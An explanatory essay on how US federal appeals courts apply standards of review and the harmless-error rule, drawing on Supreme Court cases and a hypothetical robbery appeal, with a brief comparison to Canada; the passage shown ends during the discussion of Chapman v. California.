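# Standards of Review and Harmless Error: How Appeals Courts Correct Decisions, and What This Suggests for AI

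## How trials and appeals divide the work

In an appeal, a party asks a higher court to change a lower court's decision. The higher court's judges read the record of the original trial rather than holding a new one, and sometimes hear the lawyers argue. They can change the result only under fairly strict conditions, set by two kinds of rules. A standard of review determines how wrong a decision must look before the higher court may change it. The harmless-error rule lets a judgment stand despite a proven mistake if the mistake did not matter enough to the outcome. Anyone who assigns one decision-maker to check another has to settle the same two points, whether people are checking an AI system or an AI system is checking people.

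The rules below are those of the United States federal courts. Other systems have similar rules, with different labels and details. For instance, Tennessee's rule on objecting at trial follows the federal one, according to the official comment on the Tennessee Courts' *Rule 51*.

### What the appellate court receives

The trial court hears the witnesses, receives the evidence and decides first. In some cases a jury decides the facts and the judge rules on the law. In others the judge does both. The judge also makes many smaller rulings, such as which exhibits the jury may see or whether a lawyer may have another week to prepare.

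The losing side can usually appeal to a higher court, called an appellate court. In criminal cases, however, the prosecution cannot appeal a verdict of not guilty, so a mistake that leads to an acquittal is never corrected on appeal. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's public website, the person who appeals must show that the trial court made a legal error and that the error affected the decision. Three judges, whom court staff assign at random, normally decide the appeal, and in more than 80 percent of cases they do so from the written arguments alone. Two of the three must agree to overturn a ruling. *Identifying and Understanding Standards of Review* (2019), a guide for law students from the Georgetown Law Writing Center, notes that no single appellate judge can therefore overrule a single trial judge. The panel's decision is usually final, since the federal appellate courts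 handle more than 50,000 cases a year and the Supreme Court hears argument in fewer than 100.

The three judges work from the record. A federal rule, quoted by the lawyers Magnuson and Safranski, defines it as the original papers and exhibits from the trial court, the transcript, and the clerk's certified list of docket entries. The judges take no new evidence and hear no witnesses, and U.S. Courts adds that there is no jury.

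A transcript records little besides words. If a witness went red and stared at the floor for ten seconds before answering, the jury saw it, but the appellate judges cannot know unless a lawyer described it aloud. They also don't learn anything the lawyers failed to put in evidence. If a new witness comes forward after the verdict, that may be grounds for asking the trial judge for a new trial, but the appellate court will not hear her testimony.

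### Four kinds of question

One car crash can supply an example of each kind.

- **Law.** Does the traffic code require drivers to stop at a flashing red light? The answer is the same for every driver.
- **Fact.** Was the light red when this driver reached it?
- **Mixed.** Suppose everyone now agrees that the light was red, that it was raining and that the driver was doing 40 miles an hour. Was that negligent? The facts and the legal rule are both settled, and the dispute is over whether the facts satisfy the rule.
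- **Discretion.** Four bystanders have told the jury the same story. Should the judge let a fifth one tell it? The judge weighs the value of the testimony against the time it takes, and two sensible judges could differ.

The sorting matters because each kind of question has its own standard of review, based on who is better placed to answer it. The Ninth Circuit's *Definitions* (2022), an outline of the standards from the federal appellate court for the western states, collects cases in which the choice of standard decided the result, and others in which the judges declined to choose because the result would have been the same under either standard. Lawyers still argue over the labels. The Georgetown Law Writing Center advises anyone appealing to present the complaint as a mistake of law if possible, since the appellate court then decides the question without deferring to the trial court.

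| Decision under review | Test for changing it | Deference |
|---|---|---|
| Question of law | De novo: the appellate court decides afresh | None |
| Judge's finding of fact | Clear error: a firm conviction that the judge made a mistake | Considerable |
| Discretionary choice | Abuse of discretion: the choice falls outside the permissible range, or rests on a legal or clear factual error | Wide |
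| Government agency's finding of fact | Substantial evidence: no reasonable decision-maker could have made the finding | Wide |
| Jury's guilty verdict | No rational jury could have found every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt | Wide |
| Mixed question | De novo if the work is mainly legal, usually clear error if it is mainly factual | None or considerable |

Deference means letting a decision stand even if the reviewer might have decided differently. The last column is rough because sources describe the same standard differently. The Georgetown Law Writing Center describes clear-error review as "minimal deference", one step up from none, while the Ninth Circuit calls it "significantly deferential". The Ninth Circuit's description seems closer to practice, since even the Georgetown guide says that an appeal based only on a finding of fact will probably fail.

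Mixed questions, in which a judge applies a legal test to facts, are the hardest to assign a standard of review. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Bank N. A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018), a bankruptcy dispute over whether a creditor was too close to the bankrupt company to count as an outsider. A summary on the legal news site JD Supra separates the bankruptcy judge's decision into three steps. The judge chose a legal test, which the appellate court reviews de novo, and found what had happened between the people involved, which it reviews for clear error. The judge then applied the test to those facts, and the Supreme Court held that the standard for this step depends on what applying the test involves. The appellate court should typically decide afresh if the step means spelling out the law for future cases. It should usually defer if the step means weighing the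 details of one relationship, and the Supreme Court held that deference was required in *Lakeridge*.

Congress can also set the standard of review by statute. In *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026), an immigration judge believed a Salvadoran man's testimony that a hitman had shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family. The judge still ruled that these events did not amount to "persecution", which the man had to show to get asylum. The facts were undisputed, so his lawyers argued that the appeals court should decide their legal significance afresh. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reading the immigration statute to require substantial-evidence review of the whole determination, including whether the facts amounted to persecution.

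### The filters

An appellate court takes the complaints in an appeal one at a time, and each has to get through the same sequence.

1. Did the party object at the trial?
2. Which standard of review applies?
3. Was there an error under that standard?
4. Did the error matter?
5. What remedy follows?

The first filter is that a lawyer who thinks the judge is making a mistake has to say so at the time. Under the federal rule, reproduced in Justia's *Fed. R. Crim. P. 51*, a party preserves a complaint for appeal by telling the judge, when the judge rules, what it wants done or what it objects to and why. The only exception is for a party who had no opportunity to object.

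A defendant who could have objected at trial but didn't must meet a much less generous test, called plain error. Justice O'Connor set it out for the Supreme Court in *United States v. Olano* (1993). Guy Olano and Raymond Gray, two directors of a savings and loan association, were tried over a loan kickback scheme. After three months of trial, the judge let two alternate jurors sit in on deliberations but told them not to take part. A federal rule required the judge to send them home, but no defence lawyer objected. The Ninth Circuit threw out the convictions, and the Supreme Court reversed its ruling.

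O'Connor first separated forfeiture from waiver. Someone who fails to assert a right in time forfeits it, and an appellate court may still look at the error. Someone who deliberately gives up a known right waives it, and then there is no error to look at. For forfeited complaints the defendant must show four things:

- there was an error
- it was plain, meaning clear or obvious under current law
- it affected the defendant's substantial rights, which normally means that it affected the outcome
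- it seriously affected the fairness, integrity or public reputation of judicial proceedings

Even then the court "may" correct the error, and need not.

Olano and Gray failed at the third step because they could not show that the alternates had spoken up or inhibited the regular jurors. The burden of proof mattered a lot here, since nobody knew what had happened in the jury room and whoever had to prove something about it was likely to lose. The government has to show that an error did no harm if the defendant properly objected to it, but otherwise the defendant has to show that it did. Justice Kennedy, who agreed with the result, remarked that if someone had objected and been overruled, the government would have found it "most difficult" to show the absence of harm.

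The duty to object holds even when objecting looks pointless. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Greer v. United States* (2021), two men appealed their convictions for possessing guns as felons. After their cases ended in the trial courts, the Supreme Court had ruled in another case that the government must prove such a defendant knew he was a felon. One of them, Michael Gary, pointed out that when he pleaded guilty, every appellate court to consider the point had held the opposite, so an objection would have been futile. The justices applied the plain-error test anyway. The error was plain, but both men had several earlier felony convictions and neither suggested he had evidence that he didn't know about them, so the outcome would almost certainly have been the same without the error.

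If a complaint survives the first three filters, the judges apply the harmless-error rule, unless the complaint concerns a structural error, such as a biased judge, which requires reversal regardless of its effect. If the error did matter, the judges choose a remedy. They can reverse outright, as the Ninth Circuit did with some of the counts in *Olano* for lack of evidence. They can vacate (cancel) a conviction and allow a new trial. Or they can return one part of the case to the trial court, where, for example, a judge who overlooked a relevant factor may have to reconsider the decision with that factor in mind.

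### One robbery trial, three complaints

In an invented case, Martin Hale stands trial for bank robbery. He admits taking the money. The teller testifies that he leaned over the counter and told her to step back or get hurt. Hale's lawyer says Hale grabbed the cash while her back was turned, which would be theft rather than robbery, because the robbery charge requires force or intimidation. The jury convicts, and Hale appeals on three grounds.

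The first concerns the jury instructions. The judge told the jurors to convict if they found that Hale took the bank's money, but left out the requirement of force or intimidation. Hale's lawyer objected. The Ninth Circuit's outline *Criminal Proceedings* (2022) gives de novo review as the standard when an instruction omits an element of the crime. (A complaint only about wording would be reviewed for abuse of discretion.) The three appeals judges therefore give no weight to the trial judge's opinion and need only compare the instruction with the statute. They find an error, so the government must persuade them that the jury would have convicted anyway. This is hard because the missing element was the one thing the two sides disputed. The judges vacate the conviction and send the case back for a new trial rather than acquit Hale, because a jury that believed the teller could properly convict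 him.

If Hale's lawyer had not objected, Hale would have had to show a reasonable probability that a correct instruction would have changed the verdict. He might well have failed, because the teller's testimony and a confession were against him. He would then have stayed in prison, even though the judge had left out the same words.

His second complaint is about that confession, in which he told a detective that he had "scared" the teller. Before the trial, Hale asked the judge to exclude it, testifying that the detective had threatened to arrest his sister. The detective denied this. The judge believed the detective and found the confession voluntary. The Ninth Circuit treats whether the detective made the threat as a question of fact and reviews it for clear error, with special deference to the trial judge's view of who was telling the truth. Even if the appellate judges suspect that the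 detective lied, the finding stands because it is plausible on the record. But they decide for themselves whether the confession was voluntary, given the facts the trial judge found. Both men agreed that the questioning lasted six hours and ran past midnight, and Hale has some hope of arguing that this alone was too much. If the judges decide that it was not, the complaint fails because they have found no error, and they never consider whether admitting the confession did any harm.

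The third complaint is that the judge refused to postpone the trial. Ten days before it began, Hale's lawyer asked for three more weeks to find a customer who had been standing in line and might have seen everything. The standard is abuse of discretion, and the Ninth Circuit will find one only if the refusal was arbitrary or unreasonable. It looks at four factors:

- how diligently the defence had prepared
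- how likely it was that the delay would have met the need
- how much inconvenience the delay would have caused
- how much the refusal harmed the defendant

Hale's lawyer had already had five months and still had no address for the customer, and two witnesses had booked flights. The appellate judges uphold the refusal to grant three more weeks, even though all three might say that they would have granted them.

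Defendants sometimes appeal because the trial judge refused a postponement. In *United States v. Garrett*, Judge Pregerson described the appeal of Floyd Garrett, who was convicted over an armed bank robbery after the trial judge refused a postponement on the eve of trial. Such appeals sometimes succeed. In *U.S. v. Mejia*, Judge Reinhardt considered a trial judge's refusal to delay a hearing by a single court day so that two key witnesses could testify in person about the defendant's statements and a search of his home. The appeals court vacated the rulings from that hearing.

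Hale needed to win on only one of his three complaints to get a new trial. The new jury will also hear the confession, and his lawyer will have had time during the appeal to look for the customer.

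## The reasons courts give for each standard of review

The appeals court deferred to the trial court to different degrees on Martin Hale's three complaints, from not at all on the jury instructions to a great deal on the postponement. Judges have explained this division of work between the courts in their opinions, often in cases where the Supreme Court thought a lower court had deferred too much or too little. These opinions are good evidence of why judges divide the work this way, but weaker evidence that it makes decisions more accurate, because the judges argue mainly from experience rather than measurement.

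### Questions of law

Sharon Russell began studying nursing at Salve Regina College in Rhode Island in 1983. College officials were concerned about her weight, and in her junior year she signed a "contract" that let her stay only if she attended a weekly weight-loss seminar and lost an average of two pounds a week. When she fell short, the college asked her to withdraw. She qualified elsewhere, a year late, and sued the college for breaking its agreement to educate her.

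A federal court heard the case but had to apply Rhode Island law. Under a doctrine called substantial performance, someone who has in good faith done most of what a contract requires can still enforce it. Rhode Island's highest court had applied the doctrine only to construction contracts. The federal trial judge predicted that the state court would extend it to a contract between a student and a college. He relied partly on his 18½ years as a state judge, which he said gave him "a feel for" what that court would do. The jury awarded Russell $30,513.40. The appeals court affirmed without deciding the legal question for itself, because it customarily deferred to federal trial judges on the law of their own states.

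Six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected that custom in *Salve Regina College v. Russell* (1991). Justice Blackmun argued partly that appellate judges work in better conditions for deciding legal questions. A trial judge sits alone and must spend most of the day on witnesses and evidence, while the lawyers are too busy running the trial to write long research memoranda. By the time of an appeal, the record is fixed, the lawyers have refined their legal arguments, and three judges can discuss the question. Blackmun also wanted the law to be the same for everyone. If appellate judges defer on questions of law, two trial judges in one state can read the same rule in opposite ways, and the appeals court may have to uphold both.

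A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, turns the point about uniformity into a dilemma. Suppose an appellate court upholds a trial judge's reading of a statute merely because it is reasonable. If that ruling doesn't bind other courts, nobody has settled the law. If it does, the first trial judge who happened to reach the question has settled it for everyone. The post was a response to Chad Oldfather's article *Universal De Novo Review*, which questions the usual explanations for deciding law afresh. Its author agrees with Oldfather that expertise explains little, and thinks standards of review are better understood as a way of distributing power between institutions. (The post also defends deference to federal trial judges on state law, the very practice that *Salve Regina* ended.)

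Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in *Salve Regina*, wrote that the trial judge had to predict what a particular group of state judges would do, which requires experience of those judges as well as skill in legal reasoning. Blackmun replied that lawyers can explain a state's law to an appellate judge as easily as to a trial judge. He argued that if the trial judge does know more, the knowledge will show in the written reasons, and appellate judges can use it there without relying on a colleague's "inarticulable intuitions".

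Blackmun's answer works well for interpreting a text but is less convincing for making a prediction, because someone who has watched a court for 18 years may forecast its rulings better than he can explain them. The majority in effect accepted losing some of that knowledge to get reasons that other judges could check.

### Findings of fact

Under Rule 52(a) of the federal civil rules, appellate judges must leave a trial judge's findings of fact alone unless the findings are "clearly erroneous". By the usual test, from *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1948), a finding is clearly erroneous if the appellate judges have looked at all the evidence and have a "definite and firm conviction" that the trial judge made a mistake, even if some evidence supports the finding. In *Gypsum* itself, the Supreme Court overturned findings that had some support.

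The leading application is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). In 1975 Bessemer City, a small city in North Carolina, was hiring a new Recreation Director. Four men and one woman, Auddie Boone, interviewed eight candidates. The four men voted for Donald Kincaid, a 24-year-old who had just graduated in physical education. Boone voted for Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher and the only woman to apply. Anderson then sued for sex discrimination.

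After a two-day trial the judge sent the parties a short memorandum announcing that Anderson had won, and asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings. The city's lawyers objected to the draft at length, her lawyer answered, and the judge issued a final version with these main findings:

- Anderson was better qualified, because the job covered much more than sport and her experience was broader.
- The committee had seriously questioned only Anderson about what her spouse thought of her applying.
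- The men were biased against hiring a woman.
- Their stated reasons for choosing Kincaid were pretexts.

The Fourth Circuit appeals court rejected the findings on qualifications, questioning and bias, and reversed. It thought the findings needed close scrutiny because the side that won at trial had helped draft them. From the same record, it concluded that the director's basic duty was to run an athletic programme and that Kincaid was therefore the better candidate.

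The Supreme Court restored Anderson's victory in an opinion by Justice White that O'Connor and six others joined. The justices disapproved of trial judges who simply sign findings written by the winner's lawyer. But this judge had set out the essential findings first, let the city respond, and changed the draft considerably, so the justices saw no reason for stricter review. The Ninth Circuit still promises "particularly close scrutiny" of findings that a judge has adopted from a party, although it reviews them for clear error.

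White found both readings of the record on qualifications plausible. If the trial judge had preferred Kincaid, the justices would probably have upheld that finding too. The Fourth Circuit erred by reweighing the evidence and choosing the reading it liked better.

The dispute over the interviews depended on Boone's testimony. She said that the committee had not questioned the other candidates about their wives' reactions, but then remembered making a "comment" to Kincaid about his new bride. The trial judge took the comment as a joke, prompted by her annoyance that only Anderson had faced the question, while the Fourth Circuit took it as proof that Kincaid had faced it too. White wrote that nobody could tell from the paper record which reading was right, but that Boone's tone of voice might have settled the matter for anyone in the room.

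Whether a witness's manner helps a judge spot the truth is an empirical question, and White did not rely on it alone. He extended clear-error review to findings based on documents, physical objects and inferences from other facts. Several appeals courts had been deciding such questions afresh, reasoning that they could when a finding didn't depend on credibility. White answered that Rule 52(a) contained no such exception. He also gave reasons for deference that don't depend on watching witnesses. Trial judges become good at finding facts because they do it regularly. Repeating their work on appeal would probably add very little accuracy "at a huge cost". And the parties have already put their efforts into persuading one judge, so making them persuade three more is asking too much.

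Justice Powell worried that busy appeals courts would read the decision as permission to stop studying records. He added that one could easily agree with the Fourth Circuit that the trial judge had made a mistake, since the finding of discrimination rested on fragmentary remarks that witnesses recalled years later. Justice Blackmun did not join the part about documents, because the case involved live witnesses and nobody had argued the point. Later in 1985, an amendment to Rule 52(a) stated explicitly that the standard covers both oral and documentary evidence. The Ninth Circuit now reviews for clear error even when a trial judge's findings rest entirely on a written record.

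### Discretion

The best-known account of why trial judges get so much latitude on other matters is a 1971 article by the law professor Maurice Rosenberg, *Judicial Discretion of the Trial Court, Viewed from Above*. It discusses five reasons for deference. Three are that deference saves appellate judges' time, protects trial judges' morale and brings disputes to an end. These would justify deference on anything a trial judge decides, including law, so they cannot explain why only some rulings get it. The other two apply to some rulings more than others. Some questions arise in circumstances too varied for anyone to write a useful rule, and the trial judge sees and senses things in the courtroom that never reach the transcript.

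The Supreme Court relied on both of the selective reasons in *Pierce v. Underwood* (1988). Under a federal statute, people who beat the government in court can recover their lawyers' fees unless the government's position was "substantially justified". The justices held that appellate courts should review a trial judge's decision on that question for abuse of discretion, because the trial judge may know things about the government's conduct that the record doesn't show, and because the question depends on what the Court, borrowing Rosenberg's words, called "multifarious, fleeting, special, narrow facts that utterly resist generalization". The justices added that this was so "for the time being at least", in a passage the Court repeated in *Salve Regina*. After a few hundred fee disputes, patterns might emerge, and appellate judges could then write rules and defer less.

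*Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx Corp.* (1990) concerned Rule 11, under which a judge can punish lawyers for filing papers without a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The Supreme Court again chose abuse of discretion, because the trial judge was better placed to gather the facts and apply a standard that depends heavily on them. Appeals courts can still correct legal mistakes under this standard. The Ninth Circuit, quoting a later Supreme Court case, explains that a trial judge has wide discretion only when the judge "calls the game by the right rules".

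Discretion reduces uniformity most in sentencing. Brian Gall had sold ecstasy as a college student, then quit the drug ring, finished his degree and worked as a carpenter before prosecutors charged him. The advisory federal sentencing guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months in prison, but the judge gave him 36 months of probation. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that such a large departure needed extraordinary circumstances. In *Gall v. United States* (2007) the Supreme Court restored the sentence and held that appeals courts must review sentences for abuse of discretion, whether they fall inside or outside the recommended range. The judge must calculate the range correctly and explain the sentence, and a big departure needs a stronger explanation than a small one. Otherwise, appeals courts defer to the sentencing judge, who has met the defendant, and to trial judges' greater experience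 with sentencing. Two judges can therefore give similar offenders quite different sentences, and an appeals court may uphold both.

### How courts assign mixed questions

On mixed questions, such as whether a driver was negligent, neither set of reasons is clearly stronger. Federal judge Jon Newman traces the Supreme Court's attempts to deal with this problem in *Not Shaken, Not Stirred* (2026). He objects to the word "mixed" because the legal and factual questions remain separate, and judges can still tell them apart. He counts four approaches that courts have taken to reviewing answers to mixed questions.

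In *Miller v. Fenton* (1985), the Supreme Court held that federal judges reviewing a state conviction should decide for themselves whether a confession was voluntary, which is also the question in Hale's second complaint. The Court conceded that labelling a question as law, fact or mixed is "sometimes as much a matter of allocation as it is of analysis". Judges sometimes decide first which court is better placed to answer a question, and then choose the label that gives it to that court.

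*Ornelas v. United States* (1996) took the same approach to probable cause, the test for whether the police had good enough grounds for a search. Appellate courts accept the trial judge's account of what the officers saw unless it is clearly wrong, then decide afresh whether that amounted to probable cause. The Supreme Court reasoned that "probable cause" means very little in the abstract and becomes clearer as judges apply it in case after case, and that police officers need consistent precedents to tell beforehand whether a search is lawful.

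The bankruptcy dispute in *Lakeridge* had the opposite result. A man named Rabkin had bought a claim against the bankrupt company, and his consent could get its reorganisation plan approved only if he was not an insider. According to the Federalist Society's *U.S. Bank National Association v. Village at Lakeridge*, a creditor bank pointed to his romantic relationship with Bartlett, who was involved in the sale. The bankruptcy judge noted that the two lived apart and managed their own affairs, and treated the purchase as a speculative investment. The justices saw the remaining question as whether these two people had dealt with each other like strangers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this question belongs primarily to the court that presided over the evidence, since a ruling on Rabkin and Bartlett would give future courts almost no guidance.

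The Ninth Circuit describes two later cases that fit the pattern. In the first, appellate judges decide afresh whether Google's copying of computer code was "fair use" under copyright law, because judges invented the concept and their rulings on it guide later cases. In the second, they review for clear error a finding about where a child habitually lives under the treaty on international child abduction. The Supreme Court chose that standard partly because deference shortens appeals and the treaty's drafters wanted these cases resolved quickly.

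The Supreme Court applied the same approach to veterans' benefits in *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025). Joshua Bufkin, an Air Force veteran, claimed benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder. One doctor diagnosed it, two said he did not have it, and a fourth thought he did but said others might disagree. By law, the Department of Veterans Affairs must give a veteran the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is in "approximate balance". The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which makes the department's final decisions, ruled that the evidence was not in balance, mainly because the doctor who made the diagnosis had not seen Bufkin's records. Bufkin wanted the court that reviews the Board to judge the balance for itself.

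In Bufkin v. Collins, the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the Veterans Court should check only for clear error when it reviews whether the evidence on a veteran's claim is roughly balanced. Justice Thomas reasoned that deciding this mostly involves weighing evidence. He distinguished probable cause because it is a constitutional standard, for which the justices presume de novo review, and because precedents about it guide the police, whereas a ruling on the opinions of Bufkin's four doctors would not guide anyone in later cases.

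Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought it might. She imagined two doctors on each side, one of them the Nobel laureate who discovered the condition and another fresh from medical school. Someone has to develop rules for whether that counts as balanced. She also pointed out that the Board is itself an appellate body, so the usual reasons for deferring to the people who find the facts do not apply to it. The majority's rule is hard on veterans with close claims, because reasonable people could decide those claims either way, so the Board's answer will seldom look clearly wrong.

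A year later Jackson wrote the unanimous opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Urias-Orellana et al. v. Bondi* (2026), the asylum case about undisputed death threats, and this time she required deference. She relied mainly on the statute's history. In 1992 the Supreme Court had read an earlier immigration statute to require deference on the whole question, and four years later Congress adopted very similar wording. She added a practical reason, that immigration judges' work on asylum claims is mainly fact-finding and includes deciding whether to believe the applicant, but that explains little in a case where the judge did believe the applicant. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Jackson did not need to apply that decision, because it still allows deference when a statute requires it.

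*Urias-Orellana* also resolves a question that troubled Newman. In *Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court had called the application of a hardship standard to settled facts a question of law, which seemed to imply de novo review. Jackson explained that this label determined only whether a court could hear the case, not how closely the court should review it.

### Canada and the agencies

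Canadian courts divide the work in much the same way. *The Appellate Function and Standards of Review*, an article by Supreme Court of Canada judge Malcolm Rowe, Topan and colleagues, describes the system. Appellate judges decide questions of law for themselves. They overturn a finding of fact only for "palpable and overriding error", meaning a mistake that is obvious and played a significant role in the decision. One Quebec judge compared such an error to a beam in the eye, as opposed to a needle in a haystack. American judges first look for an error and then ask whether it mattered, while the word "overriding" combines these two steps.

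On mixed questions, the Canadian rule depends on the type of case. In a criminal appeal, the judges decide afresh whether the facts satisfy the legal test. In a civil appeal, they defer to the trial court unless they can isolate a purely legal mistake, such as leaving out a required element of the test. Rowe and colleagues say lawyers often overlook this difference.

Canadian appeals courts also defer to trial judges where Americans might not expect it. They generally treat contract interpretation as a civil mixed question and so defer, while the Ninth Circuit reviews it de novo. Canada's Supreme Court has extended deference to findings about society at large, such as how a law works in practice, in cases where trial judges relied on those findings to strike down criminal laws. Robert Sharpe, a former appellate judge whom Rowe and colleagues quote, called this "a significant shift in decision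 making authority" towards trial judges.

Government agencies that hear appeals from their own staff need standards of review too. In a 2026 case quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted*, the Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from immigration judges, said that it reviews for clear error a judge's findings about what is likely to happen to a person, but decides de novo whether that treatment would amount to torture. The Board of Veterans' Appeals reviews a regional office's entire decision de novo.

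The contrast makes sense if deference is owed to the decision-maker with more information. An immigration judge hears the applicant testify. A veterans' regional office works informally and without an opposing side, and the veteran can add evidence later, as Bufkin did when he sent the Board his fourth doctor's statement. The Board may therefore know more than the office it reviews. This reasoning explains less well why the court above must then defer to the Board, which is the gap Jackson noticed.

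### If the reviewer had the same information

If appellate judges had everything the trial judge had, including a full video of every witness and the time to watch it, some of the courts' reasons for dividing the work would weaken more than others.

| Reason | Who it favours now | With equal information |
|---|---|---|
| Better information | Trial judge, on facts and judgment calls | Disappears |
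| Cost | Trial judge, on everything | Survives, and may grow |
| Uniformity | Appellate court, on anything that will recur | Survives in full |
| Finality | Trial judge, on everything | Survives in full |
| Respect for the first decision-maker | Trial judge, on everything | Partly survives |

Video may add to the work of an appeal because three people would have to watch it. Respect for trial judges is harder to classify. In Canada it starts from a presumption that trial judges are competent. Rowe and colleagues connect this presumption with public confidence, since frequent appeals would suggest that trials can't be trusted. Neither the presumption nor the concern for public confidence depends on who saw the witnesses. But appellate judges can respect a trial judge without deferring. Blackmun expected them to read the trial judge's legal reasoning carefully and then decide for themselves.

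Some decided cases already come close to this situation. Appellate judges can read documents as well as trial judges can, but in *Anderson* the Supreme Court still required them to defer to findings based on documents, to save resources, bring cases to an end and make use of the trial judge's practice at finding facts. In *Salve Regina*, both courts had access to the same Rhode Island cases, and the Supreme Court forbade deference. The difference is that a ruling on substantial performance can be used again and could affect every student in Rhode Island, while a finding about what happened in Bessemer City in 1975 matters to only one lawsuit.

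Better information therefore explains less of the deference than the opinions suggest. Much of the deference would remain without it, mostly for reasons that have little to do with the trial judge being more likely to be right. The exception is skill from practice, which doesn't always favour the first decision-maker. In *Bufkin*, Jackson argued that the specialist court above the Board had enough experience of veterans' cases to weigh the evidence itself.

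Newman ends up close to this view. He doubts that counting legal and factual "work" can settle who should decide, because applying a legal standard to facts always refines the standard a little. He suggests the choice may depend on how much judges care about producing a clear rule, though he leaves the question for further study. Judges want a clear rule for police searches, but in negligence cases, where "reasonable care under the circumstances" is about as precise as anyone can be, they are content to leave the answer to whoever hears the case. Contracts are hard for any theory to explain. Trial and appeals courts can both read the text, but many contracts affect only the people who signed them, and the Ninth Circuit and the Canadian courts have chosen opposite rules.

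### Do the labels follow the results?

A cynic would say that judges decide who should win and then pick the standard that allows that result. The concession in *Miller v. Fenton* about "allocation" sounds like an admission of this, and Newman quotes a 1943 tax case in which the Supreme Court said that the effect of such general rules would depend largely on "the attitude with which the case is approached". SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Supreme Court, reports that the facts increasingly remain in dispute even in that court. In its example, *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), the majority described a football coach's prayers on the field after games as quiet and personal, while the dissenters printed photographs of him surrounded by kneeling players.

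In The Regulatory Review, Sarah Paoletti, a law professor who runs an immigration clinic, raises a similar suspicion about asylum. Government lawyers persuaded the Supreme Court in *Urias-Orellana* that courts must defer when the agency decides that mistreatment is not persecution. Two months later, the Board of Immigration Appeals decided for itself whether mistreatment would be torture, and took away protection that an immigration judge had granted a transgender woman from Jamaica. The two standards come from different sources and can be consistent in theory. In practice, the agency can decide afresh whether an immigration judge was right to grant protection, but courts must defer to the agency when it denies protection.

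In *Salve Regina*, Russell's lawyers used a version of the cynical argument to defend deference. They said that appeals courts claiming to defer on state law were really deciding it afresh, so the Supreme Court had no reason to interfere. Blackmun refused to assume that judges write their opinions disingenuously, but he accepted that the standard often makes no difference. If the appellate judges agree with the trial judge, they affirm under either standard, and if they think the trial judge was plainly wrong, they reverse under either. The standard matters only when they disagree with the ruling but can't call it a clear error. As an example, he cited *In re McLinn*, in which a Ninth Circuit panel said it would affirm under the deferential standard but reverse under de novo review.

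*Anderson* also counts against the cynical view that judges choose a standard to suit the result, since the justices said they would probably have upheld the opposite finding as well. So does Jackson's record. She dissented in *Bufkin* because she wanted closer review for veterans, then wrote the opinion that denied it to asylum seekers, because she read the two statutes differently. These cases can't show how often judges choose a standard to suit a result, because a judge who did so would be unlikely to write it down. In using the word "allocation", *Miller v. Fenton* acknowledges only that judges choose who should decide a type of question and attach the label afterwards. That choice then binds them in later cases, whichever side it helps.

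## When a proven error does not undo the result

Martin Hale's jury might have convicted him even with the right instruction on force or intimidation. Appellate judges face that possibility whenever they find a mistake, under any standard of review. A little over a century ago, many of them ordered a new trial anyway. Today they usually uphold the conviction if they are confident enough that the mistake made no difference, but they disagree about what "made no difference" means.

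### From technicalities to statutes

The American rules began as a reaction to how readily English and American judges overturned judgments for errors. According to *The Riddle of Harmless Error Revisited* (Greabe, 2016), English appellate judges before 1835 generally upheld any judgment they thought had reached the right result. A decision that year cut back the practice, and by the middle of the century judges were ordering new trials after almost any error. Parliament told them to stop in civil cases in 1873 and in criminal cases in 1907, but they mostly carried on. This is surprising in the criminal cases, because English law did not allow a retrial after a successful appeal, so the defendant went free.

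American appellate judges did much the same. In *State v. Campbell* (1908), Missouri's highest court threw out a conviction because the indictment ended with "against the peace and dignity of State" instead of "the State". One trial judge called the appellate courts "impregnable citadels of technicality". Supreme Court Justice Rutledge later wrote in *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946) that a criminal trial had become a game of sowing errors in the record, which the lawyers played again at the retrial.

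After a long campaign by lawyers and scholars, including the future Chief Justice William Howard Taft, Congress passed a harmless-error statute in 1919. It required courts to disregard technical errors that "do not affect the substantial rights of the parties". Some senators feared the statute would weaken protections for people accused of crimes, and the Senate's judiciary committee at one point wanted to confine the rule to civil cases. By 1927 about eighteen states had similar statutes, and by 1967 every state had a harmless-error statute or rule. But Congress had not explained how to tell whether an error affects substantial rights.

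### Three tests

Rutledge gave the basic answer in *Kotteakos*. For a 5 per cent commission, Simon Brown arranged government-insured home-improvement loans for customers he knew wanted the money for other things. Prosecutors charged 32 people with a single conspiracy, but the evidence proved at least eight separate ones, with only Brown in common. The trial judge had told the jurors that they could use the words and acts of any conspirator against all the others. The appeals court recognised the mistake but upheld the convictions because it considered guilt "so manifest".

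The Supreme Court reversed. Rutledge wrote that appellate judges must ask what effect the error had, or may reasonably have had, on the jurors who decided the case, not whether the defendant is guilty or whether a second jury would convict. The conviction stands if the judges are sure that the error had no effect or a very slight one. They must reverse if it had a "substantial and injurious effect or influence" on the verdict, or if they are left in "grave doubt" about that. The Court had found a similar mix-up harmless in an earlier case with two conspiracies and four people. But Rutledge thought that with eight schemes and 32 defendants, the danger of jurors transferring guilt from one group to another was too great.

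He refused to set a single rule about the burden of proof. Relying on a congressional report, he wrote that someone who complains of a technical error must show that it did harm, but that if an error naturally tends to cause harm, the side defending the verdict must show that it did none. The justices explained in *Olano* that under the modern federal criminal rule, the government normally must show that an error was harmless if the defendant objected at trial.

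A stricter test applies to errors that violate the Constitution. The US Supreme Court set it in *Chapman v. California* (1967). Ruth Chapman and Thomas Teale stood trial for robbing, kidnapping and murdering a bartender, and neither testified. The prosecutor repeatedly told the jury that only the defendants could explain certain facts and that they had chosen not to. California's constitution allowed such comments at the time. After the trial, the US Supreme Court held in another case that such comments penalise people for using their right to silence. California's highest court acknowledged the violation but upheld both convictions because it saw no "miscarriage of justice".

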